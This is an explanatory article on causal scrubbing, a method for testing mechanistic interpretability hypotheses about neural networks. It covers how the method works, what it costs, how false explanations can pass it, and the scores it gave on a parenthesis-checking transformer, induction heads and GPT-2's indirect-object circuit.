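# Limitations of causal scrubbing as a test of interpretability claims

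## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation, and what it costs

Causal scrubbing, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests whether a proposed explanation of a neural network's internal workings is correct. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the parts of a trained network produce its outputs. Researchers write down what information they think each part of the network carries. A program then randomly swaps the network's internal values in every way that should be harmless if they are right, and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

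Causal scrubbing treats a network as a graph, in which each node is a computation and each edge carries the result of one computation into another. An activation is the value that a part of the network computes on a given input. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, many of the nodes are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour.

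Before 2022, interpretability researchers mostly judged their explanations by ad hoc checks. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* cites two examples from that year. Meng and colleagues had a theory of where the language model GPT-2 stores facts. They overwrote the activations there, and the model then behaved as if the new fact were true. Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence for their account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Assessing such work means understanding both the explanation and the behaviour in depth and then using judgement, which gets harder with larger models and teams. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program checks automatically that a stated property holds.

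Researchers usually tested explanations by ablation, replacing an activation to see whether performance suffered. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that ablations suit claims about which parts matter, but generally not claims about what information each part handles. Causal scrubbing can test both kinds of claim. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If it does only that, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should not change the output.

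### What a hypothesis consists of

Causal scrubbing always tests an explanation of an average, the expected value of some function f over a dataset. Usually f is the loss. The correct labels are then part of each input and the loss calculation is part of the graph, so the hypothesis has to explain why the model gets such a low loss on this data. The hypothesis has three parts.

- **The model graph, G.** It has to compute f exactly, but researchers may redraw it however they like as long as the new version is extensionally equivalent, meaning that it gives the same output on every input considered. They can split a sum into its terms, lump several computations into one node, or copy a node whose output serves two purposes.
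- **The interpretation graph, I.** This is the simpler, human-readable account. Its nodes compute things like "is the first number greater than 3?"
- **The matching, c.** It pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have the corresponding edge, and input goes with input and output with output. (In mathematical terms, c is an injective graph homomorphism.)

The matching only pairs nodes of I with nodes of G, and any node of G without a partner counts as unimportant for the behaviour. The matching gives no rule for translating "yes" into an activation. The test therefore checks whether two inputs that get the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at the matching node of G, which is a bit weaker than the claim researchers usually have in mind. The authors think this is enough to test the hypotheses they care about, but they concede that some incorrect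 ones will pass.

### The algorithm on a small example

In the authors' example, each input is three numbers and a true-or-false label. The model graph has nodes A, B and C, which all feed into D, and the loss compares D with the label. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, and D computes whether at least one of these holds. The hypothesis also treats C and the third number as unimportant.

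The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation carries the same information on both inputs. We can therefore run the model on the first input, give A the activation it has on the second, and expect the model to perform just as well. We can't swap only B's activation in this way, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input.

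C corresponds to nothing in the interpretation, so it can take its activation from any input in the dataset. Values passed along individual connections can also be swapped. A supposedly depends only on the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach A can come from other inputs.

The full algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, roughly like this:

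1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7, True).
2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on whether either number exceeds 3. Suppose it is (8, 0, 4, True).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with D's input about the first number, so any input where that number is above 3. For B, draw one where the second number is *not* above 3, since D's input has a 0 there. For C, draw anything.
4. Within A, keep the first number of A's input and take the other two from a random input. Treat B likewise, keeping the second number.
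5. Run the computations forward on this patchwork and record the loss against the reference label.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and take the average.

B's answer is now "no", although it was "yes" on the reference input. The hypothesis allows this because A's "yes" is sufficient if D computes whether at least one condition holds. If the model also used B for something else, the swap would affect the loss. The model with all these swaps made is called the scrubbed model. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed model's average loss should be close to the original model's.

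Scrubbing disturbs more of the network than most tests of circuits do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) restates the algorithm formally and notes that the swaps affect every connection in the network, both inside and outside the proposed circuit. In a later review under the Redwood Research post, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, guessed that a simpler one would not have worked, because the goal was to get a single number for a whole explanation and he saw no way to do that without applying every intervention at once.

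Scrubbing can also be described mathematically by unrolling both graphs into trees, so that every path from input to output begins at its own copy of the input. With n copies, scrubbing amounts to running the unrolled model on n inputs drawn from a joint distribution. Chan and colleagues prove that this is the maximum-entropy (most random) distribution subject to one constraint. The values arriving at each node of the interpretation must have the same joint distribution as they would if all n copies held the same input, drawn from the dataset. Loosely, the algorithm keeps the correlations specified in the hypothesis and removes as many others as it can.

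### Why the authors swap in real activations

To test whether part of a network matters, researchers can set its activation to zero, set it to its average over the dataset, or replace it with the activation the same part produces on another input. The third method is called resampling ablation. Early circuit work used zeros and means, and resampling was a common alternative by the time of *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024).

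The authors justify replacing an activation with one from a random other input by considering what people mean by "this part doesn't matter". A more sensible reading than the literal one is that the behaviour may rely on the activation's general range and spread, but not on anything it carries about the current input. An activation from a random other input fits this reading closely, since it keeps the usual spread and cuts the link to the current input. The phrase can't mean that nothing downstream uses the activation, because replacing it with an enormous number wrecks the output in real networks.

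Replacing activations with zeros or means tests a slightly different model. Neither zero nor the mean need be close to any activation the model actually produces, so later parts of the network may receive values they never met in training, and their behavior is then hard to predict. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a quantity and gives larger answers when one irrelevant part is set to its mean. Mean ablation makes this part look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, but improves the score on data where it guesses too low.

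Fixed values also remove variation that the model may depend on. The authors give the example of a model trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but when M2 is switched off it uses M3 instead and does nearly as well. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input lowers performance, which correctly shows that the model was using M2. The authors admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the worry seems fair to me for any ablation that a network can detect as a missing part.

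### The score

The raw result is an average loss, which is hard to compare across tasks. Redwood therefore places it on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = (shuffled-label loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled-label loss − original loss) × 100%

The shuffled-label loss is the model's loss when its outputs are paired with the labels of other, randomly chosen inputs. It corresponds to the least informative hypothesis, that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. This baseline is lenient because it is higher than the loss of a well-calibrated guess made without seeing the input.

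Suppose the shuffled-label loss is 4.0 and the original loss is 0.5. A scrubbed loss of 1.2 then gives a score of 80%. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. If the swaps happen to lower the loss to 0.3, the score is about 106%, and if they raise it to 4.7, the score is −20%. The authors describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and warn that it doesn't mean much as a fraction.

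### What it costs

An ordinary run of a network computes each node once and reuses the result. Causal scrubbing can't do this, because it draws a different input each time the recursion reaches a node by a different path, and then has to compute the node again. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of paths through the interpretation, which can be far larger than the number of nodes. An interpretation with ten layers of two nodes each, where every node feeds both nodes in the next layer, has twenty intermediate nodes and 1,024 paths. With twenty layers, it has over a million paths.

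Transformers are prone to this problem because each component reads the summed output of all the components in earlier layers, and so has an edge from every one of them. A coarse hypothesis still takes little computation to test, because the algorithm runs the unimportant parts on a random input and doesn't recurse into them. The computation grows as researchers add detail. In Redwood's study of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, testing the final hypothesis meant combining up to 51 different inputs in one run. Of these, 42 went to a single attention head, one for each position in the sequence. Two other heads took four each, and the last input supplied everything the hypothesis left out.

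Causal scrubbing's worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the interpretation, as one of its authors confirmed in reply to a reader. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls the method impractical for "somewhat complicated" hypotheses for this reason. That paper's own algorithm, ACDC, builds on causal scrubbing but avoids the exponential running time by considering only hypotheses about whether each path matters, not what information it carries. Each of these hypotheses is quick to test, but ACDC has a great many edges to search.

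An obvious remedy is to follow a small random sample of the tree and leave the rest alone. Researchers have proposed this, but they don't know how much less strict it would make the test. The tree allows many inputs to mix in one run. If A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and B and C both feed D, then swaps on the ordinary graph can bring at most two different inputs together at D, while the unrolled version can bring three, one per path. Some wrong hypotheses may fail only under the richer mixture. Redwood also tried several ways to reduce the computation.

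Causal scrubbing also takes human effort. Chan and colleagues report that formalising their hypotheses "took some work", though they found it valuable to have them in a common language. Part of the work is settling questions that an informal explanation leaves open, such as whether four unimportant activations should all come from the same random input or from four different ones. The two choices can give different results. By default, Redwood uses one random input for all the unimportant values that feed a given node, and samples a new one for each other node.

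The dataset also has to contain suitable inputs to swap with. If a hypothesis involves a particular first name at three positions in a text and a particular last name at three others, even a web-sized dataset probably contains only one such text, so the test has nothing to swap in. Continuous quantities also make swaps hard to find, because the standard algorithm only swaps inputs whose values match exactly. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised version that assigns probabilities to swaps, but it had unresolved conceptual problems.

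Shlegeris called the method "moderately annoying to implement" and gave this as one likely reason few people had built on it. Redwood released its code, but in the comments under the post, newcomers were advised to write their own because Redwood's would probably be more trouble than it was worth. One reader wrote a limited version over a weekend.

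## False explanations that pass the test

A wrong explanation can get a high score. This is easiest to see by running causal scrubbing on small artificial programs, where researchers already know the right explanation. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) did so in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, and the method did well in their first experiment. Their program added four random digits in a fixed order, and they scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order gave a mean squared error of 0. So did the order with the first two digits exchanged, which has the same intermediate sums. For the other orders, the error grew with the number of intermediate sums that the hypothesis got wrong. For comparison, shuffled labels gave an error of 68.2.

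In this case the score reflected how wrong the hypothesis was. But the program made no mistakes, so a swap could not improve its output.

### Cancellation

If a model already makes mistakes, swapping its activations can also improve its output. Scheurer and colleagues call it cancellation when swaps improve the output on some inputs and worsen it on others, so that the changes don't show up in the average.

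In their main example, each input is a list of numbers and the correct answer is the sum. The last number is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The model computes the sum correctly and then adds 2, so it is always off by 2. Under the false hypothesis, the model adds up every number except the last, which doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing therefore gives the model the last number of a random other input:

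| Real last number | Swapped-in last number | Error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| either | the same | 2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 1/4 |

The mean absolute error is 0 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100% of the loss, even though it is wrong about which numbers the model uses.

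Changing the loss function only partly helps. With squared error, scrubbing raises the loss from 4 to 0 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/2 + 16 × 1/4 = 6, so the average loss now shows the damage. But if there are three digits before the last number, the shuffled-label loss is 55.5, and the loss recovered is (55.5 − 6) / (55.5 − 4), or about 96%, which would look like a very good explanation on a trained network.

The model's constant error makes the cancellation possible. Without the extra 2, scrubbing would raise the mean absolute error from 0 to 1 and the loss recovered would drop to about 83%. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly on the task, and they advise caution with such models.

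They also give a smaller example with two bits, where the correct answer is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 (the XOR function). The model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, which they count as 100% recovered. However, the error with shuffled labels is also 0.5, because the model does no better than chance. The formula then gives 0/0, so the percentage is undefined.

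### Swaps that give the model the answer

Redwood's researchers constructed a case in which the swaps supply answers that the model couldn't work out. The input is a number together with a mode, easy or hard, and the two modes are equally common. The task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, which is a scrambled version of the number. The model can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", and it scores as follows:

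| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Suppose the model cannot compute hashes. A blind guess has an expected score of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 in easy mode and (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 in hard mode. The best policy is to guess in easy mode and answer "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average score of 0.25.

One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess on easy inputs and *the correct answer* on hard inputs. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same value under the hypothesis. If a hard input's correct answer is 1, half the time its replacement is another hard input with the answer 1, and the model outputs "I don't know". The other half of the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the model guesses 1. The model then outputs 1 and scores 10 points, because the replacement was chosen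 to match the original input's correct answer.

Hard inputs now average 5 points. Easy inputs drop from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of their replacements produce "I don't know". The overall average is (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real model's average.

A jump that large would make most researchers suspicious. The bigger worry is that a gain like this can offset a drop elsewhere, so a hypothesis can leave out something the model needs and still score near 100%.

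### Missing parts and averaged-out noise

Redwood Research describes two more realistic sources of such gains. One can arise when a model relies on a rule of thumb that works only some of the time and has other parts that inhibit the rule. If researchers study only inputs where the rule works, the inhibitory parts only hurt performance. If a hypothesis omits these parts, causal scrubbing can replace their activations with ones from other inputs, where they were inhibiting a different answer. The rule of thumb then performs better than it does in the original model.

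Suppose the rule adds 5 points to performance, the inhibitory part takes away 2, and a third part adds 2. The full model gets 5 points. A hypothesis that includes only the rule also gets 5, so it looks complete even though it omits two of the three mechanisms.

The other source is noise. Networks often store several features in the same neurons, and the features then interfere with each other. If two activations carry the same random error, the errors add up in full, but they partly average out if causal scrubbing draws the activations from different inputs. When the errors are equal and perfectly correlated, drawing them separately halves the variance of their sum. This improves a loss that depends on that variance, even if the hypothesis explains nothing about the network.

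Redwood encountered this problem with its parenthesis checker. One attention head in the model detects signs of imbalance at every position, and a strong sign at a single position can change the answer. The researchers first drew the head's input at each position from a separate sequence, and recovered 77% of the loss. They then made the hypothesis more specific, so that each position's input combined four pieces from four different sequences. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and should be harder to pass, but the score rose to 84% because the mixing sometimes diluted misleading signs of imbalance. The researchers did not accept the improvement as legitimate.

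### Explanations that the swaps can't tell apart

Some wrong explanations pass even when averaging hides no errors. If every even number in a dataset is above 100 and every odd number is below it, an "even number" detector and an "above 100" detector sort the inputs into the same two groups. Causal scrubbing permits the same swaps under both descriptions, so they get the same score. When two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, mistaking one for the other lowers the score slightly, perhaps too little to notice.

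A similar problem arises with extensionally equivalent explanations. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a small program that returns true or false for a pair of digits from 1 to 9, and explained it with a different formula that gives the same answer for every such pair. The scrubbed loss was 0, against 0.49 for random labels. A reader pointed out that the two formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign, as the digits 1 to 9 always do. Someone who relied on the explanation for other inputs could therefore predict the wrong output. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an explanation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

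*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also uses sorting as an example. Causal scrubbing tests each node of an interpretation only up to extensional equivalence, meaning whether it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If one node is "sorts the list", a high score is therefore no evidence about whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. In the comments, one reader replied that researchers can reduce this limitation by breaking quicksort into several smaller nodes, and the authors agreed. Quicksort divides a list into the items below and above a chosen value, while mergesort sorts the two halves and then combines them. Swaps that preserve quicksort's intermediate results would generally scramble mergesort's, so a network that used mergesort would fail the finer test.

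The extreme case is a hypothesis under which everything matters. Its interpretation has a node for every node of the model, and each one passes on all the information it receives. No two different inputs are interchangeable anywhere, so causal scrubbing makes no real swaps. The model keeps its full performance, and the hypothesis scores 100% without explaining anything about how the model works.

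Redrawing the model graph can also let uninformative explanations pass. For example, a giant lookup table of the model's outputs is extensionally equivalent to the original graph. If the model is perfect, its loss is 0 on every input, so the constant 0 is a valid replacement for the whole calculation. Redwood holds that causal scrubbing should check whether an explanation is faithful, and that it was never meant to guarantee that the explanation is mechanistic or informative. That seems reasonable, but it makes a score hard to judge without looking at how much the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

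### How causal abstraction compares

Causal abstraction is a related framework in which we change the network and its explanation in matching ways and check whether the effects match too. In the earlier example, A and B supposedly check whether the first two numbers exceed 3. If both numbers are below 3, we can replace A's activation with its activation from an input whose first number is 5, and set the matching node of the explanation to "yes". The explanation's output changes from "no" to "yes", and the network's should as well.

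Causal scrubbing would never make that change, because it only swaps activations that are supposed to be interchangeable. *Causal Abstraction* points out that causal scrubbing uses the explanation to choose which inputs to swap in and never intervenes on the explanation itself. Causal abstraction is stricter because the explanation has to predict what the network will do after a change, so an explanation that merely passes everything along fails. Causal abstraction also compares outputs on each input before averaging. In the sum example, changing the last number changes the model's output but not the explanation's, so the mismatch shows up immediately.

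In another respect causal scrubbing is stricter, because unrolling the network into a tree lets it mix more inputs in a single run.

The full definition of causal abstraction requires every intermediate value to match, but researchers usually compare only the final outputs. Their test can therefore accept an explanation with invented steps that never affect the output. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness. Early versions of the causal abstraction test also changed only one node at a time, so they accepted some wrong explanations when the answer depended on a majority of several parts of a network and no single change could alter that majority. Later versions change several nodes at once.

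So each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Researchers could require explanations to pass both, but it isn't clear that they should. Stricter criteria tend to force an explanation to include more of the network, and nobody has shown how much the extra strictness helps an explanation hold up on new kinds of input.

### Looking at individual inputs

Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on each input, not only the average, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing so. This check exposes the false explanation in the sum example. Averaged over many swaps, the error on lists ending in +1 falls from 2 to 1, while the error on lists ending in −1 rises from 2 to 3. The check also exposes the false explanation in the hash-guessing game, where hard inputs gain 5 points each.

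The objection is that researchers often want to explain only an average, such as why a model does well on a dataset. If features interfere at random inside the model, an explanation scores worse under a per-input comparison for failing to reproduce that noise, even if the noise doesn't help explain why the model does well. A critic in the same thread replied that something with no net effect on one dataset can matter a great deal on another. For example, a leftover memorised circuit might do no harm in the test but ruin the model's performance elsewhere. The critic's point seems strong to me whenever people want to use the explanation to predict behaviour on new data, which is one of the main reasons to want one.

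Per-input losses still miss some false explanations. In the example with the inhibitory part, a missing −2 and a missing +2 can cancel on every input. Per-input losses also don't help when features coincide in the data or when an explanation permits no swaps.

### Letting an adversary add detail

Redwood responds more broadly that interpretability explanations are defeasible, meaning that a good argument for one, unlike a mathematical proof, can be overturned by a later argument. Redwood suspects that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and that the problem is probably NP-hard (roughly, too slow to solve in general). If so, it is unfair to blame causal scrubbing for accepting some false ones. But this doesn't help anyone find the argument that would overturn a particular explanation.

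One proposed way to detect a false explanation that passes causal scrubbing is to let an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. The method then tests the original hypothesis and the adversary's together, making only the swaps that both allow. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

This works well on the hash-guessing game, where the adversary adds that the mode matters, so hard inputs can replace only hard inputs. The smuggled answers disappear, and the average falls from 2.625 back to 0.25. For the parenthesis checker, the adversary can require all the pieces at one position to come from the same sequence, which undoes the spurious gain. In the inhibition example, adding the inhibitory part lowers the explained performance from 5 to 3 and shows that something else is missing.

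In the comments under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris suggested that this amounts to testing a hypothesis with whichever permitted set of swaps makes it look worst. Scheurer and colleagues replied that looking at the worst case would avoid their examples of cancellation. Another commenter objected that the two procedures differ, and the examples bear this out:

- **Adding detail catches the XOR case.** The adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then keep their own first bits, and the model is always wrong on them. The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.
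- **Adding detail misses the sum case.** Whatever the adversary adds, the swapped-in last numbers are still +1 half the time overall. The model never undershoots, so the mean absolute error stays at 2.
- **Always swapping in the same value does the reverse.** If every list gets a last number of +1, the error is 2 on half the lists and 4 on the other half, for an average of 3. But in the XOR case, a fixed first bit is right exactly half the time, and the error stays at 0.5.

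A worst-case score, which uses the most damaging swap for each input, would catch both. Scheurer and colleagues expect such a score to be less smooth and less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. It would probably also fail many explanations that are roughly right, since even unimportant activations carry some noise that an adversary could exploit.

The adversarial scheme remained unfinished because the researchers couldn't always combine two hypotheses. An adversary may need to redraw the model graph, as the original researchers did. If the two redrawn graphs have different shapes, it may be impossible to combine them, and then it is unclear which swaps the combined hypothesis should permit. Forbidding redrawing would avoid this problem, but most practical hypotheses depend on redrawing. Redwood also lacked a good way to reward specific explanations. One idea was to limit how much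 randomness a hypothesis may remove from the swaps, which would count against hypotheses that claim everything matters. An explanation that survived many rounds of added detail might also be far too complicated for a person to understand.

The Alignment Research Center, whose work on heuristic explanations strongly influenced causal scrubbing, had tried to solve essentially the same problem of combining explanations, but had not succeeded. Its later work includes a related approach to estimating a model's average behaviour from its structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a checker that flags a model's output only if three conditions all hold. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance of holding and the model's structure shows they are independent, the chance of a flag is about 10⁻¹⁸, far too small to measure by running the model on random inputs. The estimate depends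 on the independence claim, and an overlooked correlation could make it wrong by many orders of magnitude.

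## What the scores mean on trained networks

Unlike with an artificial program, researchers don't know the right explanation of a trained network in advance, so they have to rely on the score to judge their own. Scores in three early applications ranged from 22% to 93% and were hard to interpret.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research's parenthesis checker is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads up to 40 parentheses and outputs the probability that they balance. On the random sequences in Redwood's tests, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003 nats (a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms).

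A sequence balances if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if, counting from right to left, the opening ones never get ahead. Redwood's researchers had studied the model by hand and thought it checked both conditions. Their hypothesis made three claims:

- **Roles.** Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two "counting heads" check that the totals are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. A "depth head" checks the running count.
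- **Counting inputs.** The counting heads read from the position of the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has written the overall proportion of opening parentheses.
- **Depth inputs.** The depth head reads from every position, and each position carries the result of the running count there.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles only | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
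| Roles and counting inputs | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Roles and depth inputs | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the hypothesis gets more specific, and the errors accumulate. The loss for all three claims is about the sum of the losses in the two rows above it.

The researchers learned more from comparing related hypotheses than from any single score. Their first version of the roles claim left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start, and it scored 88%. That score alone didn't show that anything was missing, but adding the check raised it to 93%. They also gave the counting heads the earlier head's output from a random sequence, which should lower the score sharply if the counting heads depend on that output. The score only fell from 88% to 84%.

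Small inaccuracies can also have large effects when the depth head's input at each position comes from a different sequence. If each of 40 draws had a 2% chance of carrying a misleading sign of imbalance, 55% of balanced sequences would get at least one. The first version of the depth claim, which scored 77%, had a loss of 3.61 on balanced sequences. Its score rose to 84% when the researchers accounted for the earlier head's stray attention to parentheses on the wrong side of each position. This correction was real, unlike the spurious gain from mixing sequences, which also brought the score to 84%.

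### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes Redwood's other application of the method, to a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. The researchers wanted to explain how two induction heads in the upper layer determine what to copy. An attention head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match.

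In the standard account, the query is the current token (a word or piece of a word). The keys come from a "previous-token head" in the lower layer, which labels each position with the token before it. The value is the token at the matching position. If "ley" followed "urs" earlier in the text, then at the next "urs" the head finds "ley" and predicts it again.

The researchers tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately and then together:

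| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all lower-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four lower-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

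The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, because it makes a definite claim about what the lower heads do. Adding a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an", brought the score to 89%.

Redwood had asked some of the original induction-heads researchers to guess the standard account's score, and their answers were roughly right, so the low score was not a great surprise. The test text also favoured induction, because Redwood used only passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. Scores were lower on all tokens.

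### The indirect-object circuit

The language model GPT-2 small tends to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified a circuit of attention heads for this task, which is called indirect object identification. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". When they replaced every activation outside the circuit with its mean, 87% of the original difference remained.

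Alexandre Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the same circuit while working at Redwood. He tested two hypotheses on 100 samples:

- **All MLPs allowed.** The MLP layers, which process each position separately, could act freely along every path in the circuit. The scrubbed model kept 50% ± 57 of the logit difference.
- **Direct connections only.** MLPs could help prepare the circuit's inputs, but only direct connections between its heads survived. The scrubbed model kept 22% ± 64.

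The ± figures are standard deviations across samples. The averages are more certain, to within about 6 percentage points by the usual standard-error formula, so noise doesn't explain the drop from 87%.

Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. One was that resampling does more damage here than replacing activations with their means. The other was that causal scrubbing tests paths, while the original test kept or removed whole heads. In the original test, the heads that output the name could still read the correct output of the circuit's induction heads. The circuit diagram has no such connection, so causal scrubbing removes that information.

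He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought based on the 87%, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit was still one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths mattered too. He didn't know why the results varied so much, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

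### What counts as zero

Any such percentage depends on what researchers count as 0%. For the parenthesis checker, 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, which is 4.30. Only 26% of the test sequences balance, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balancing would have a loss of 0.573. It would score 87% on Redwood's scale, well above the 72% for the full hypothesis.

If the constant guess were the 0% baseline instead, the roles-only hypothesis would score 48% rather than 93%. Adding the counting inputs would lower the score to 8%, and the full hypothesis would score −113%.

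The shuffled-label loss is so high because the model is extremely confident. With shuffled labels it is wrong 39% of the time, so the average loss per mistake is about 4.30 / 0.39 = 11 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. The scrubbed model stays confident even when the swaps have corrupted its evidence, so its mistakes greatly increase the loss.

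Redwood's researchers used this to defend the 72% result. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's output to make it less confident would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. They reported no such test, but the accuracy figures give them some support. The scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time, so the scrubbed output carries information about the input. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, still objected that Redwood shouldn't expect others to care about results worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

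Lawrence Chan, one of the method's developers, illustrated the same problem for language models. In his example, random performance is a loss of 10 nats, the model reaches 2.1, and the scrubbed model reaches 2.6, so the score is (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 93.7%. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach 2.6. If so, the explanation may cover only what the small model can do and leave out whatever makes the large one better.

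The induction study used a much stricter zero point. Its 0% is the loss when the two induction heads get their outputs from another text, which is 0.213. The original loss is 0.160, so the whole scale covers just 0.053 nats. If 0% had been a shuffled-label loss of 2, for example, removing all of the heads' information would have scored 97%. The 86% for induction heads and the 88% for the parenthesis checker are therefore not comparable. For the indirect-object circuit, 0% means the model has no preference between the two names.

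Later work uses other zero points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) assigns 0% to the model with every node set to its mean. A percentage is much easier to judge when researchers also report the raw losses and the loss of a constant guess or a smaller model.

### Averages or individual outputs

Redwood compares average losses partly so that explanations don't have to account for noise. A randomly initialised network is the extreme case. Its outputs vary from input to input although it does nothing interesting, and matching each output would mean explaining all that variation.

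One reader objected with the example of a network that has learned to output sin(x) and is tested on data where the correct answer is always 0. Its mean squared error over a full cycle is 1/2. If the swaps turned its output into cos(x), the error would still be 1/2 and the hypothesis would recover 100% of the performance, even though the scrubbed network computes a different function. Comparing the two networks' outputs directly would reveal the difference and wouldn't require labels.

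Chan agreed with Redwood's choice for explaining good performance, but thought it insufficient for understanding a model's failures. This choice can matter a lot. For example, he noted that the indirect-object circuit holds up poorly if researchers average the absolute gap between its logit difference and the model's, so that gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a similar problem for the same circuit. On average the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but the score varies widely between individual prompts, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged over prompts before or after the circuit's are divided by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. Averaging first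 gives 1.8 / 2.05, or 88%. Dividing first gives 75% and 600%, which average 338%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores are harmless. These scores occur mainly on prompts where the full model shows almost no preference, so the calculation divides by a number near zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This is a good reason to measure individual errors as differences rather than percentages, but the errors on other prompts remain.

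### Choosing what to swap in

The score also depends on where the replacement activations come from. Resampling removes only information that varies across the dataset. Variengien drew replacements from sentences with the same template but different names, so the replacements still carried the information that a name should come next. Replacements from ordinary web text would mostly have removed that information.

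A tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program shows how the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. The model computes the proportion of x's so far in a string, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if ablation sets activations to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if ablation resamples them, which preserves it. An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for search algorithms based on resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct answer was also defined by resampling.

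The score also depends on which unimportant activations are drawn from the same input. In the induction study, the researchers took all of a text's replacements from one other text, and they kept the same pairs throughout to make comparisons less noisy. In the parenthesis study, they drew some of the depth head's unimportant inputs separately at each position. Drawing them from one sequence instead made the loss worse, though the choice made little difference elsewhere. If this choice differs between tests of two hypotheses, a difference in score may have nothing to do with what the hypotheses claim.

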